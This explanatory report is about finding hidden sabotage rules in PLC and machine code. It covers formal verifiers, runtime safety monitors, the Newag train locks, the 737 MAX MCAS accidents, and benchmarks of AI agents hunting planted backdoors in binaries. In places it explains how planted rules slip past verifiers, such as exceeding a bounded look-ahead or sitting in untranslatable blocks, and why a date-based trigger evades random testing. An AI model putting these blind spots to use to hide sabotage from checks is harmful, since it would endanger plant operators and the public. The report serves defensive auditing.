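In *Detection of Ladder Logic Bombs in PLC Control Programs* (2024), Iacobelli, Rinieri and colleagues built 30 tampered and 30 clean programs to test their own verification system, and reported very high accuracy and precision. On the same programs, ESBMC-LLB found all 30 hidden rules and recovered every trigger. It proved 29 of the clean programs safe. It returned "unknown" for the last one, which is also safe, because the inductive step failed.

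*PLC-Defuser* (Rinieri, Iacobelli and colleagues, 2026), by a group with several of the same members, provided a harder test, using 150 tampered and 150 clean programs based on a simplified water treatment plant. These programs calculate with decimal numbers, and the original ESBMC-PLC+ rejected about 95 per cent of them before checking them. The Manchester researchers therefore added a looser setting that replaces whatever the tool cannot translate with arbitrary values.

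| Programs | Hidden rules found | Clean programs flagged | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by Iacobelli and colleagues | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | strict |
| Generated by the Manchester researchers | 155 of 155 | 0 of 155 | strict |
| Water plant, first release | 149 of 150 | 0 of 150 | loose |
| Water plant, later version | 73 of 150 | 0 of 150 | loose |

In the strict setting, the only one for which the researchers make strong claims of proof, the tool found 75 of the same 150, rather than 149. It leaves out blocks that it cannot translate faithfully, so it missed payloads inside certain error-handling constructs and behind some timers. A "safe" verdict does not cover these blocks, which leaves the operator close to the problem that the method was meant to solve. The looser setting flagged one clean program when the researchers tried it on the set by Iacobelli and colleagues.

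The later version of the water-plant set contains loops that square a number on every pass. After ten passes the solver has to work with the 1,024th power of the original number, and it runs out of time. The tool still found all 50 rules that use a timer, but only 12 of the 50 triggered by a particular input and 11 of the 50 triggered by a fault code. Other solvers and settings did not help.

PLC-Defuser avoids this difficulty by first mapping the program's branches and picking out those that look like triggers. It then uses model checking to find out whether a suspicious branch leads to a harmful payload. It can detect a branch that comes before a loop without solving the arithmetic inside the loop. Rinieri and colleagues report no false alarms and an average time of less than half a second per program. The Manchester researchers accept that PLC-Defuser performs better on the nonlinear programs.

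They expect their own tool to be better at finding disguised triggers, because a tool that selects branches by their appearance can miss one that looks unusual. That seems plausible, but they compared it with their own imitation of PLC-Defuser's pattern search and never ran PLC-Defuser itself. PLC-Defuser does not prove that a program is free of hidden rules, and neither does the approach in Miranda and Hayashi's *Static analysis for Ladder Logic Bombs (LLB) detection in Programmable Logic Controllers*, which uses statistical techniques to classify programs by their structure and logic.

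Every payload in the two outside collections is an endless loop, and the added counter catches any endless loop, whatever triggers it. The researchers tested the check for falsified outputs only on programs they had written themselves. These results therefore provide little evidence about the many other ways someone could make a robot fail at a chosen moment.

### What "proved safe" covers

The proof covers only the stated properties. A program with a hidden payload passes if the payload always finishes and breaks none of them. A rule that copies production data to a memory card would normally pass. So would one that lowers a displayed temperature by two degrees, unless somebody had required the display to match the sensor. The Manchester researchers acknowledge this limit. They suggest comparing a suspect program's outputs with those of a trusted version, cycle by cycle, which would need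 no list of properties, but they have not built this yet.

Properties can also be wrong. One of the test programs in *ESBMC-PLC+* starts motor A, waits for a timer, then switches A off and B on. The tool proved that the two motors never run together. It then found a violation of a second property, that B never runs while A is off, which Dantas and colleagues describe as a real defect in the program. But together the two properties forbid B from running whether A is on or off, so any program that runs B must violate one of them. The defect seems to be in the second property, and an operator who changed the program to satisfy both would have a motor that never starts.

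The model may also differ from the machine. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) describes a project of the research centres CERN and GSI in which the manufacturer had locked some function blocks. The engineers wrote a simplified substitute for one of these blocks and used a model checker to confirm that it followed the block's timing diagram. This is a reasonable way to look for mistakes in the code around the block. But if the manufacturer had hidden a rule inside the block, the substitute would not contain it, and any proof that relied on the substitute would miss it.

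ESBMC-PLC+ also relies on a separate compiler to translate one of the PLC languages into C, and nobody has formally proved that this translation is correct. Nuclear engineers check such steps more carefully. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes how the French company Framatome generates C code from diagrams of function blocks. A second program compares the code with the diagram, for example to confirm that each block runs after the blocks that supply its inputs. This program must not share any source code with the generator, because a shared fault could hide an error. The C compiler runs only after this check has succeeded.

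Finally, the proof applies only to the file that the verifier read. The operator still needs a hash or a comparison to show that the controller runs the same program, and must trust the firmware that interprets it.

These tools need the control program in a readable language, and most operators don't have it in that form. In *Discovering Blind-Trust Vulnerabilities in PLC Binaries via State Machine Recovery*, Dong, Raj and colleagues (2026) show that model checking is sometimes possible with machine code alone. Their tool, Ta'veren, looks for the variables in which a program stores its current stage and uses them to reconstruct the stages and the transitions between them. It then checks the result against the user's safety rules.

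Ta'veren found 17 places in 22 compiled PLC programs where an unexpected sensor value led to a safety violation, and three more in the software of a rover and a drone. One program filled a water tank whenever the low-level sensor indicated that it needed water, without checking whether the high-level sensor already indicated a full tank. These flaws were oversights, but a planted instruction that broke the same safety rule would show up in the same way. The tool does not work on the proprietary machine code of many large manufacturers, including Siemens and Rockwell.

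### Checking each program before the controller runs it

An operator can also require every new program to pass the check before it is loaded. *A Trusted Safety Verifier for Process Controller Code* (McLaughlin, Zonouz and colleagues, 2014) presents a small computer that sits on the cable between the plant's network and the PLC. It intercepts every program sent to the controller and passes on only those that satisfy the plant's safety properties. It checks the low-level code that the controller receives, so the operator does not need the original source.

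The device's position on the cable matters because Stuxnet added its code on the engineer's computer, and a device further down the line would receive the altered version. McLaughlin and colleagues also assume that the device has its own alarm, because an infected computer could suppress a warning on the screen. They further assume that only someone physically present can change the properties.

They tested the device with a traffic-light program to which they had added a few instructions that turned the lights green in both directions. The device rejected the program and gave a counterexample in which five of the six light timers are off and the sixth switches from on to off. It then ran the program with these values and identified the instruction after which both lights were green.

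It treats a timer as a value that may switch on in any cycle, so a rule that waits ten days is no harder to find than one that waits a second, as long as the rule uses the PLC's own timer. However, this also means the device may reject a safe program because of a combination of timer values that could never occur.

A rule that keeps its own count of cycles can still escape detection, because the device looks only a limited number of cycles ahead. In the traffic-light tests it looked up to 14 cycles ahead, and at that depth the slowest step alone took about 17 minutes on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. McLaughlin and colleagues point out that an attacker could count to 15. They propose rejecting any program that can produce more than 14 different outputs in a row, or raising the limit for plants that need such programs. The device does not protect against forged sensor readings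 or compromised firmware, and it does nothing once the program is running.

### Limits enforced while the machine runs

If nobody can prove that the control program always obeys a property, a second system can enforce the property during operation. The simplex architecture does this with a complex controller that performs well, a simple and highly reliable controller, and a safety check that switches from the first to the second (University of Illinois, *Simplicity to Control Complexity*). Crenshaw (2008) traces the architecture to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha and describes it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

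The safety check has to act before the machine reaches the limit. Suppose a robot arm moves towards a fence at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 metres to stop. If the check runs every 10 milliseconds, the arm can travel another centimetre between checks. The simple controller therefore has to take over at least 26 centimetres from the fence, whatever the complex controller commands. Dong and colleagues make a related criticism of systems that monitor a plant for unusual behaviour: they may raise the alarm when the machine is already heading for an unsafe state.

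The complex controller can be a trained network or a program that nobody outside the manufacturer has read. Only the simple controller, the check and the switch have to be correct, and these may be small enough for a proof. The tool Copilot generates C code for monitors that check a running system, and *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) presents a verifier that proves that the generated code matches the monitor's specification. The proof still depends on the compiler Clang working correctly.

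A monitor on the same computer as the suspect program offers weaker protection than a separate one, since the program might change the monitor or the readings it receives. In *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum argue for separation because it reduces complexity, but it also helps against hidden rules. An independent safety controller has its own processor and sensors and can cut the power to the motors directly. Stuxnet's looped recording of sensor values would not have reached such a controller with its own pressure gauge. The emergency stop on the Yarbo mowers was not independent in this way, and an intruder could re-arm the mowers after a stop.

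These systems keep the arm away from the fence whether a planted condition, a programming mistake or a broken sensor would have sent it there, but they don't search for the hidden rule. A rule that stays within the limits, such as one that sends data or slows the robot slightly, still has its full effect. So does a rule that stops the robot, because stopping is usually the safety controller's own response to an emergency.

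If the safety controller records the time and the sensor readings whenever it takes over, the last readings before a takeover may include the trigger. An analyst can then search the code for comparisons with those values, or replay them on a robot in an empty room.

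## How much machine code can a person read before a deadline?

Reading machine code is slow, and the people who have to do it rarely set their own deadlines. In the best-documented case, three Polish researchers took about two months to get a blocked passenger train running and several more months to explain why it had stopped. In an exercise with industrial controllers, three of five teams found none of the rules the organisers had planted. The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had seconds to react to a rule that was not in their manual.

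### Weeks: getting a blocked train to run

Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in south-western Poland, has eleven Impuls trains made by the Polish company Newag. Each needed a major overhaul after a million kilometres. An independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), won the contract with a bid of about $5.5 million, some $750,000 below Newag's, according to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023). SPS took the first train apart, sent the components to their makers for checks and reassembled it using Newag's roughly 20,000-page manual. The on-board computer then showed that the train was ready to move, but the inverters, which supply the motors with current, stayed off. The same happened with a second train.

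According to *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?*, Newag's white paper on the affair, the contract allowed 60 working days for each train. Each day a train stood idle in the workshop cost more than $1,000 in penalties, and several trains were soon idle. The railway had to cut its timetable because its six longest trains were out of service.

BadCyber reports that the manufacturer, Newag, refused to help. But according to Newag's chronology, SPS asked on 22 April 2022 for an offer to get one train running, and Newag replied two weeks later with a request for missing information. Newag also complains that SPS never asked for a licence for the control software.

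Somebody at SPS eventually typed "Polish hackers" into Google and found Dragon Sector, a team known for winning security competitions. Two of its members, Michał Kowalczyk and Sergiusz Bazański, took the job together with Jakub Stępniewicz, who knew industrial automation. They had a train that would not move, two spare on-board computers and some development software from the computer's manufacturer, but no documentation of the computer. The development software could load a new program but could not copy out the existing one. When they tried loading an older version of the program, one of the spares stopped responding.

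In the end they found a debugging connection and copied the memory through it byte by byte. The computer has a TriCore processor, a type common in cars. There were few good disassemblers for it, so the team had to improve the decompiler Ghidra before they could read any of the code. The program also contained no readable text that might have shown them where to start. They had been working for a month and a half when SPS told them that the railway planned to end the contract in a week and give the work to Newag.

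Nobody could have read the whole program in a week, so the team looked for differences between computers. They had copied the memory of several, some from trains that ran and some from trains that should have run but didn't. Almost every train had a different software version with different functions, so most of the differences were irrelevant. But a few stored values were set in one train and zero in another. The team could test these values at a desk, because a computer outside the train runs briefly before it detects that the rest of the train is missing. During that time, it shows whether it would switch on the inverters.

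With less than a day left, the researchers found a combination of values that seemed to work. Then a capacitor in the last working computer burned out, and they had to repair the computer with parts from the other one. It was ready at 2 a.m. One of the researchers took it to the workshop on a train that ran late, and when he connected it, the Impuls still did not start. The team worked out that they had forgotten one value. The Impuls started at 8:42, and when the railway's delegation arrived at 9:30, it decided to keep the contract with SPS.

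The team had got the train running by changing stored values, but they did not yet know why it had stopped. A running train was enough for SPS. The work was still much less than an audit, because the rule that had set those values remained in the program and the team could not say when it would take effect again.

### Months: finding out why it had stopped

The three researchers gave a public account under their nicknames. Redford, q3k and MrTick, in *Breaking DRM in Polish trains*, say that they unlocked the first train in August and had enough evidence to notify the authorities a few months later. BadCyber puts the work at hundreds of hours, on code from dozens of trains. They found several rules, and the selection differed from train to train:

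- Standing still. The train locked if it had not run for a set time, which 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Say Manufacturer's Repair DRM Killed Train's Power, Broke Compressor* gives as 21 days. This was the most common rule, according to Titterington (2024), in *Hacking a train*.
- A place. The train locked after at least ten days inside one of several areas, which turned out to be workshops that could service it.
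- A replaced part. The program compared a component's serial number with the one it expected.
- A distance. One train had code to make it fail after a million kilometres, when the overhaul was due.
- A date, on which the program reported a fault in the compressor.

The rule about places is hard to understand unless the reader recognises its decimals as coordinates. One of its areas lies between latitudes 53.13845 and 53.13882 and longitudes 17.99011 and 17.99837. This is a strip about 41 metres from north to south and 550 metres from east to west, roughly the shape of a rail yard. It is beside the main station in Bydgoszcz, at a site of the rival manufacturer PESA. Another area was one of Newag's own workshops, but there the rule also required a separate setting, presumably so that somebody could test it.

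q3k (Bazański's nickname) writes that drivers could release the lock with an undocumented combination of keys in the cab, and that newer versions of the software dropped this combination but kept the lock. According to BadCyber, the change came after news of the first successful repair. Some trains also had a mobile-phone modem that received the state of the lock. When the team removed one of these modems, everything else kept working.

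The date rule is the easiest to misread. It reports a compressor fault if the day is 21 or later, the month is 11 or later and the year is 2021 or later. A hurried reader would take this to mean "from 21 November 2021 onwards", and the programmer may have meant the same, since the train was due for servicing that month. But the program checks each number separately:

| Date | Day 21 or later | Month 11 or later | Year 2021 or later | Fault reported |
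|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2021 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 21 November 2021 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 December 2021 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 25 January 2022 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 21 November 2022 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

All three conditions hold on the last 10 days of November and the last 11 of December, a total of 21 days a year. In 2021 the train went into the workshop earlier than planned, stayed there through those days, and returned to service in January 2022. So the fault first appeared on 21 November 2022, when no maintenance was due. Mechanics found nothing wrong with the compressor, but the train would not raise its pantographs, the arms on the roof that collect current.

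A tester who tried this train on a random day would have had a 94 per cent chance of seeing nothing. If the tester could set the train's clock, they could have tried all 365 dates of a year and found the rule without reading any code. The lock also releases itself on 1 December and 1 January (rysiek, 2024, *Newag admits*), so it looks much like a loose contact or other intermittent fault.

The researchers found the date rule but, according to rysiek, left that train as it was. They could release the other locks by changing values in the part of the memory that holds settings, but the date rule has no stored value to change. Removing it would require altering the program itself, and the railway would then need a new certificate before the train could carry passengers.

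BadCyber counts 29 trains whose software the team analysed, with undocumented functions in all but five. Titterington gives 24 affected trains out of 30.

### Newag's denial and its lawsuits

Newag denies putting anything into its trains to make them fail or to keep competitors from servicing them. In the white paper, it argues that it had no motive, because maintenance brings in only about 5 per cent of its business and breakdowns damage its reputation. It blames SPS for taking on work without the necessary software and licences, and suggests that unauthorised interference could have caused all kinds of faults.

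The order of events counts against that last suggestion, at least for the researchers. The trains had already stopped when SPS hired the researchers, and an Impuls at another workshop, in Szczecin, had failed in the same way. Newag has since weakened the suggestion itself by stating in its lawsuit, as rysiek reports, that the researchers installed no modified software. Newag uses this statement to argue that a 2021 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union does not apply. The court ruled that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors in it, but Newag argues that changing a stored value corrects no error. It also argues that neither the railway nor SPS had a licence.

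The cab display is a separate system with its own program. After one of Newag's updates, it showed a copyright warning if the train ran after standing still for more than 21 days. The lock used the same number of days, which is hard to explain as an accident. Newag cites these warnings as evidence that the researchers knew they were breaking the law, but when rysiek asked what triggers them, a spokesman said the company did not know because it had not written the warnings.

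Olszewski (2025), a state secretary in Poland's digital ministry, told parliament that the national computer emergency team judged the researchers' technical reports credible and that the regional prosecutor in Kraków was handling the case. According to wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki*, Newag says it commissioned an audit from an expert at a research institution, who did not confirm the locks. The audit's value depends on what the expert examined. The researchers read machine code from trains in service, and an auditor who read only Newag's source code, or a newer version, could honestly find no locks.

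Newag is suing SPS and members of the team in two courts. It wants more than 6.4 million złotys in Warsaw for breach of copyright and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk for damage to its reputation, as Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* reports. The first hearing took place in August 2024, when the judge refused Newag's request to exclude the public. Newag also tried to sue Paulina Matysiak, a member of parliament who had raised the matter there. A court in Tarnów rejected that suit because of her immunity, and the company then asked parliament to lift it, according to wPolityce's *Chcą odebrać immunitet Matysiak!*

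The railways could get a train running faster by paying Newag than by reverse engineering its software. Redford, q3k and MrTick report in *We've not been trained for this* that operators told a parliamentary group they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, and that the work took ten minutes. Newag told rysiek that its technicians had restored the integrity of the systems through "diagnostics, verification, and validation". An operator who pays for such a repair gets the train back but learns nothing about the rule that locked it.

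### Hours: finding planted rules in an unfamiliar program

Govil and colleagues measured how well people find hidden rules when they know there is something to find. At an event at their university, they gave six teams from companies and research institutions three tasks on an industrial controller. The teams worked remotely, with a plant manual and the manufacturer's programming software. In the first task, a rule read a sensor, changed the value and could send it outside. To find the rule, a team had to follow each sensor reading through the program and notice code that used one without needing it. In the second, a block that looked like ordinary addition falsified a reading, and the team had to recover the true one. The third program contained an error that halted the controller.

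The researchers excluded one team because it got its answer by an unrelated method. The other five teams succeeded in four of 15 attempts. One team solved all three tasks, one solved only the first, and three solved none.

Five teams are too few to give a rate. One fully succeeded, so the true proportion could be anything from under 1 per cent to about 72 per cent. Some participants also had little experience with ladder logic, unlike a plant's own engineers. But the teams could read the program in its original language, and each task came with a description of the goal. An auditor with a decompiled program and no initial suspicion has a harder job.

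Studies of experienced reverse engineers suggest that the good ones read less of a program than the others. Daniel Votipka and colleagues interviewed 16 of them for *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2020), and had each one go through a program they had recently analysed. The participants first got an overview of what the program does, for example from its text and the system functions it calls. They then scanned the parts that looked relevant, and only afterwards concentrated on specific questions, usually by running the code. The Dragon Sector team would have learned very little from such an overview, because their program had no text and ran on an undocumented computer.

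In *RE-Mind* (2022), Alessandro Mantovani and colleagues studied how 39 novices and 33 experts read two unknown programs in assembly. They blurred everything on the screen except the block of instructions that the participant was looking at, so they could record what each person read and for how long. Participants spent an average of 3 hours and 47 minutes on the task, and the programs were far smaller than a robot's firmware. The experts tended to dismiss irrelevant blocks sooner. That saves time in a puzzle with one answer, but it could lead them to miss a rule that someone has made to look irrelevant.

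How a tool presents code also makes a large difference. In 2016, Khaled Yakdan and colleagues asked 21 students and nine professional malware analysts to answer questions about decompiled code. Participants solved about three times as many tasks with the researchers' own decompiler, which was designed for readability, as with Hex-Rays, the leading commercial product of the time. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), Zion Basque and colleagues tested 24 novices and 24 experts with and without help from a language model. The help roughly doubled the novices' understanding, to about the experts' level, but the experts gained little. Participants worked for 109 hours in total, or a little over two hours each, so the experiment did not measure the effect on tasks that take months.

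### What happens when readers hurry

A rough upper limit for careful reading is 200 lines of code an hour, based on a study by Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk (2009). They analysed records from a training course in which software developers wrote assigned programs and logged their time and mistakes. Developers who reviewed their code at that rate or slower found a little more than half of the faults, and faster reviews found fewer.

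At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 548 hours, or nearly 14 working weeks, to read the 109,504 lines of C++ that Figure's balancing network replaced. That estimate is optimistic for an auditor, because the developers in the course were reading short programs they had written themselves, in source code with all the names in place, and still missed almost half of the faults. A bigger team would finish sooner, but people who each read one part of a program can easily miss a rule that is spread over several parts.

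Deadlines don't always make the work worse. Mika Mäntylä and colleagues (2014) had 54 people review requirements and develop test cases, once under time pressure and once without. Under pressure they worked more efficiently and did not detect significantly fewer defects. But the tasks were well structured, the pressure was moderate and the participants knew when they had finished. Someone looking for a hidden rule in machine code doesn't know whether there is one, so they have no natural point at which to stop, and under pressure they would probably just read less.

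What readers are looking for may matter more than how much time they have. Larissa Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review a code change that contained a security flaw. Those asked to pay attention to security had about eight times the odds of finding it. Also giving them a checklist did not help significantly. For an operator with one afternoon, "find out what can stop the arm" is therefore a better assignment than "check the firmware".

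### Seconds: the 737 MAX

Nobody can read a machine's code while it is already moving. The operator can only recognise that something is wrong and do what they have practised. Two aircraft accidents show how little this can achieve when the pilots do not know the rule the aircraft is following.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was supposed to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. MCAS triggered when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were up, and a sensor reported that the wing met the air at too steep an angle. Its payload turned the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

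According to the 2020 report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in March 2016 to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training. The FAA agreed. Boeing expected MCAS to work in the background and pilots to rarely encounter it. For the airlines and their pilots, it was still a hidden conditional instruction, although nobody meant it to do harm.

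MCAS turned the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control column, which also turn the stabiliser. But if the sensor reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again.

The House committee found that federal guidance assumed a pilot would respond within four seconds. In that time, the stabiliser would have moved 1.1 degrees. It also found that Boeing had evidence against this assumption, because one of its test pilots needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as catastrophic. By ten seconds, the later version of MCAS would have finished its full movement.

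The US National Transportation Safety Board explained in 2019 that Boeing's tests had been too easy because they left out the faulty sensor. Boeing had made the stabiliser move in a simulator and watched how pilots coped, but a faulty sensor would have set off several other warnings at the same time. In both accidents, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. The crews had to work out which of these signs mattered while the stabiliser was pushing the aircraft's nose down.

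The first accident was Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. According to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, MCAS activated more than 20 times while the captain repeatedly trimmed the nose back up. Soon after he handed control to the first officer, the aircraft dived.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft the night before, with the same faulty sensor, and had landed safely. After the stabiliser had moved automatically three times, their captain switched off the electric motor that turns it. He did not know about MCAS either, but he treated its effect as a runaway stabiliser, for which pilots had a procedure. A third pilot was in the cockpit, which may have helped. The crew's entry in the maintenance log did not mention the shaking column or that the captain had switched off the motor,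 so the next crew did not learn that doing so had worked.

By the time of the second accident, on 10 March 2019, Boeing and the FAA had told airlines what a faulty sensor could do and which switches to use. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 still crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The preliminary report by Ethiopia's accident investigators gives the times to the second:

| Seconds after MCAS first acted | What happened |
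|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | MCAS turned the stabiliser by its full 2.5 degrees |
| 12 | The pilots began to trim the nose up |
| 20 | MCAS acted again |
| 35 | The first officer called for the cut-out switches |
| 41 | MCAS commanded a third movement, but the stabiliser no longer responded |

The crew identified the right action in 35 seconds, while a stall warning was active throughout. That is fast for a diagnosis, but nearly nine times as long as the guidance allowed. With the motor off, they had to turn the stabiliser by hand, and the first officer reported that this did not work. The aircraft was flying very fast, which increases the force needed. About two and a half minutes later the electric trim was back on, MCAS activated again, and the crew could not recover.

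The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, after Boeing changed both the rule and the manual. MCAS now compares both sensors and does nothing if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Pilots also have to practise the situation in a simulator. The software changes matter most here because they reduce what the payload can do before anybody has understood it.

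### What has to be ready beforehand

The Dragon Sector team spent much of its first month and a half on preparation, such as finding a way to copy the memory and getting a disassembler to work. In the final week, the team made the comparison that got the train running. An operator could do most of this preparation after buying a machine, before anything goes wrong and penalties start to accrue.

| Time available | What people can realistically do | What they need to have already |
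|---|---|---|
| Months | Explain the conditions that can block or change an important command | A copy of the machine code, spare hardware and the legal right to analyse both |
| Days or weeks | Compare a failed machine with a working one, change stored values and test the result | Memory copies from healthy machines, tools for the processor and a way to run the controller on a desk |
| Hours | Read up to about 1,600 lines of source code in a working day, or trace one command | A reference copy to narrow down the lines, the names of the variables and one precise question |
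| Seconds | Carry out one practised action | A list of everything the machine does on its own, a way to disable it, and limits on its force and range |

The purchase contract should give the operator the legal right to read the control software. Koleje Dolnośląskie bought its trains without a licence for that software, and the missing licence is now part of Newag's case against the people who repaired them. Newag has recommended that train owners seal important service and diagnostic connectors to keep unauthorised people from interfering with the controls. Seals make tampering easier to notice, but operators who accept them should keep the right to break them, because the only way the team found to copy the program was through a debugging connection.

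Memory copies are only useful if they were made while the machine worked. It's best to make one at delivery and one before and after each service, and to note the date, the place and the serial numbers of any new parts. If the machine then fails to start, the operator can compare two copies of its memory made a few days apart. The Dragon Sector team had to compare different trains with different software, which took most of its effort in the last week.

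For the last row of the table, the operator has to test the emergency action on the real machine and check what happens afterwards. The Ethiopian crew switched off the correct motor but then couldn't move the stabiliser by hand. A robot arm that loses power may drop what it is holding, and a mobile robot may roll down a slope. Whoever writes the procedure should test for these effects with an empty gripper and nobody nearby.

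## How well do AI systems find hidden conditions in machine code?

AI agents can search a compiled program in minutes or hours for a few dollars, which often takes people weeks or months. In February 2026, the best agent found about half of the rules that researchers had planted in ordinary server programs. By September, newer models could solve most of a harder test that included silent hidden triggers. An agent can therefore point an operator to suspicious code, but if it finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the program is clean.

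### How an agent works through a program

An agent is a language model that runs software tools, reads their output and chooses the next step. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) divide its work on a compiled program into eight stages. The agent identifies the file type and processor, disassembles or decompiles the code, and finds the branches that matter. It then recognises what the code around them calculates, names the method if it is a known one, and works out which conditions an input must satisfy (for the stopping rule, this would be a reading of 12). Finally, it writes a program that produces such an input, and submits the answer. Most agents read decompiled code from Ghidra or IDA Pro, according to *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026), so a decompiler's mistakes can mislead them too.

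Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, describe how Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 searched a web server in which they had hidden a rule. The rule ran any command that arrived in an undocumented part of a web request. The agent found it within five minutes:

1. It listed the server's files, which included 26 shared libraries.
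2. It searched their readable text for words such as "shell" and "backdoor", without success.
3. It listed the system functions that each library uses. One library used `popen`, which runs commands.
4. It looked up which function called `popen`, decompiled that function and saw that the command came from the web request.
5. It checked that the main program really used this function.

The function still had its original name, `li_check_debug_header`, and the agent treated the name as a warning sign. An operator can't count on hidden code having such a revealing name. A hidden rule that stops a robot arm also doesn't need to call a suspicious system function, because it can call the same stopping routine that every safety rule uses.

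Benkraouda and colleagues tested nine models as agents on 88 puzzles, each of which required recovering a secret text from a program. On hard puzzles, the agents usually recovered the program's structure but failed to understand what it did. Raising the spending limit for failed runs that had reached it seldom helped; Claude Opus 4.7 then solved 14 per cent of them and GPT-5 solved 10 per cent. Newer models may do better, since the test included none later than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7.

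### BinaryAudit: rules planted in server programs

The web server was part of BinaryAudit, a set of 33 tasks that the company Quesma built with Michał Kowalczyk, who had helped analyse the Newag trains. They planted rules in four open-source programs: the web server lighttpd, the network service dnsmasq, the remote-login server Dropbear and the load balancer Sozu. The agents received free tools such as Ghidra and compiled programs of up to about 40 MB, without the source code. In most tasks, a detection counted only if the agent gave the starting address of the function that contained the rule. In a few, the agent received three programs and had to say which ones contained a rule.

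Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result in February 2026, succeeding in 49 per cent of runs. Gemini 3 Pro reached 44 per cent and Opus 4.5 reached 37. Grabowski and colleagues had not disguised the rules heavily and thought a skilled person could find them fairly easily. Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6* lists 19 detection tasks with about three runs each, so 49 per cent means roughly 28 successes in 57 runs. A run took 45 minutes and cost $4.30 on average. Two tasks involved time bombs, which are rules that wait for a certain time. Opus 4.6 identified the one in lighttpd in every run and the one in Sozu in none.

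In one case, Grabowski and colleagues added a few lines to dnsmasq, which assigns network addresses, so that it ran any command contained in a certain field of an incoming message. Opus 4.6 located the right function and the call that starts the command, but concluded that the call was normal because dnsmasq legitimately runs scripts when it assigns an address. It did not trace where the command came from, which would have exposed the hidden rule.

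Models also reported rules that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro described a setting for the lifetime of stored data as a backdoor that executed whatever text the user entered. The source code shows that the program reads the setting as a number and never executes it. Across all models, 28 per cent of runs on clean programs produced a false report. Opus 4.6 failed about six of its 24 runs on clean programs, all but one on Dropbear.

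BinaryAudit provides little evidence about current models. In late November 2026, the ranking in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* covered 26 models but omitted GPT-6 Astra and every version of Claude Fable. The best detection rate was still 49 per cent, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had matched with false alarms on 17 per cent of clean programs. A version of GPT-5.2 Codex detected 46 per cent with no false alarms. The overall pass rates can mislead because they also count clean programs and simple exercises with the tools. In Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.4*, GPT-5.4 has an overall rate of 38 per cent, although it found only 2 per cent of the planted rules.

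### SRE-Bench: programs that no model has seen

A model may know dnsmasq from its training data, which can help it notice a change or, as with Opus 4.6, lead it to give the change an innocent explanation. A typical robot's code is unpublished, so its operator needs to know how well agents analyse unfamiliar programs. To test this, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, wrote 19 programs from scratch, averaging 16,916 lines each. They compiled the programs in different ways and added protection against analysis to many of them, which produced 262 versions with six tasks each. Building the whole set, called SRE-Bench, took more than 5,000 hours of expert work.

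Another test measured how much familiarity helps. When about 200 lines of a public compression program were changed, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved all eight versions for two or three dollars each. On a new compression program of realistic size, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of eight versions and GPT-5.5 only three, at 9 to 14 times the cost.

The tasks closest to a search for hidden conditional instructions use four dungeon games. Each game contains six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play, produce no message or sound, and are not mentioned in the manual. Some harmless parts of the game use the same kinds of code and serve as decoys. To get credit, the agent has to submit a list of moves, and a checking program replays the game with those moves to test which hidden behaviours they trigger.

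The model makers also ran the test internally, without safeguards against misuse and without a spending limit. These are the shares of programs on which a model completed all six tasks, with the figures for games averaged over the four programming languages:

| Model without safeguards | All programs, one attempt | All programs, within four | Games, one attempt | Games, within four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
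| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 68% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% | 54% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 68.7% | 13% | 25% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 61.8% | 5% | 16% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes Mythos as Claude Fable with fewer safeguards, so the last row is the best available guide to what Fable 5.1 could do without them. Hidden triggers were harder than the average task for all four models. The only two program versions that Astra failed to solve fully in four attempts were games.

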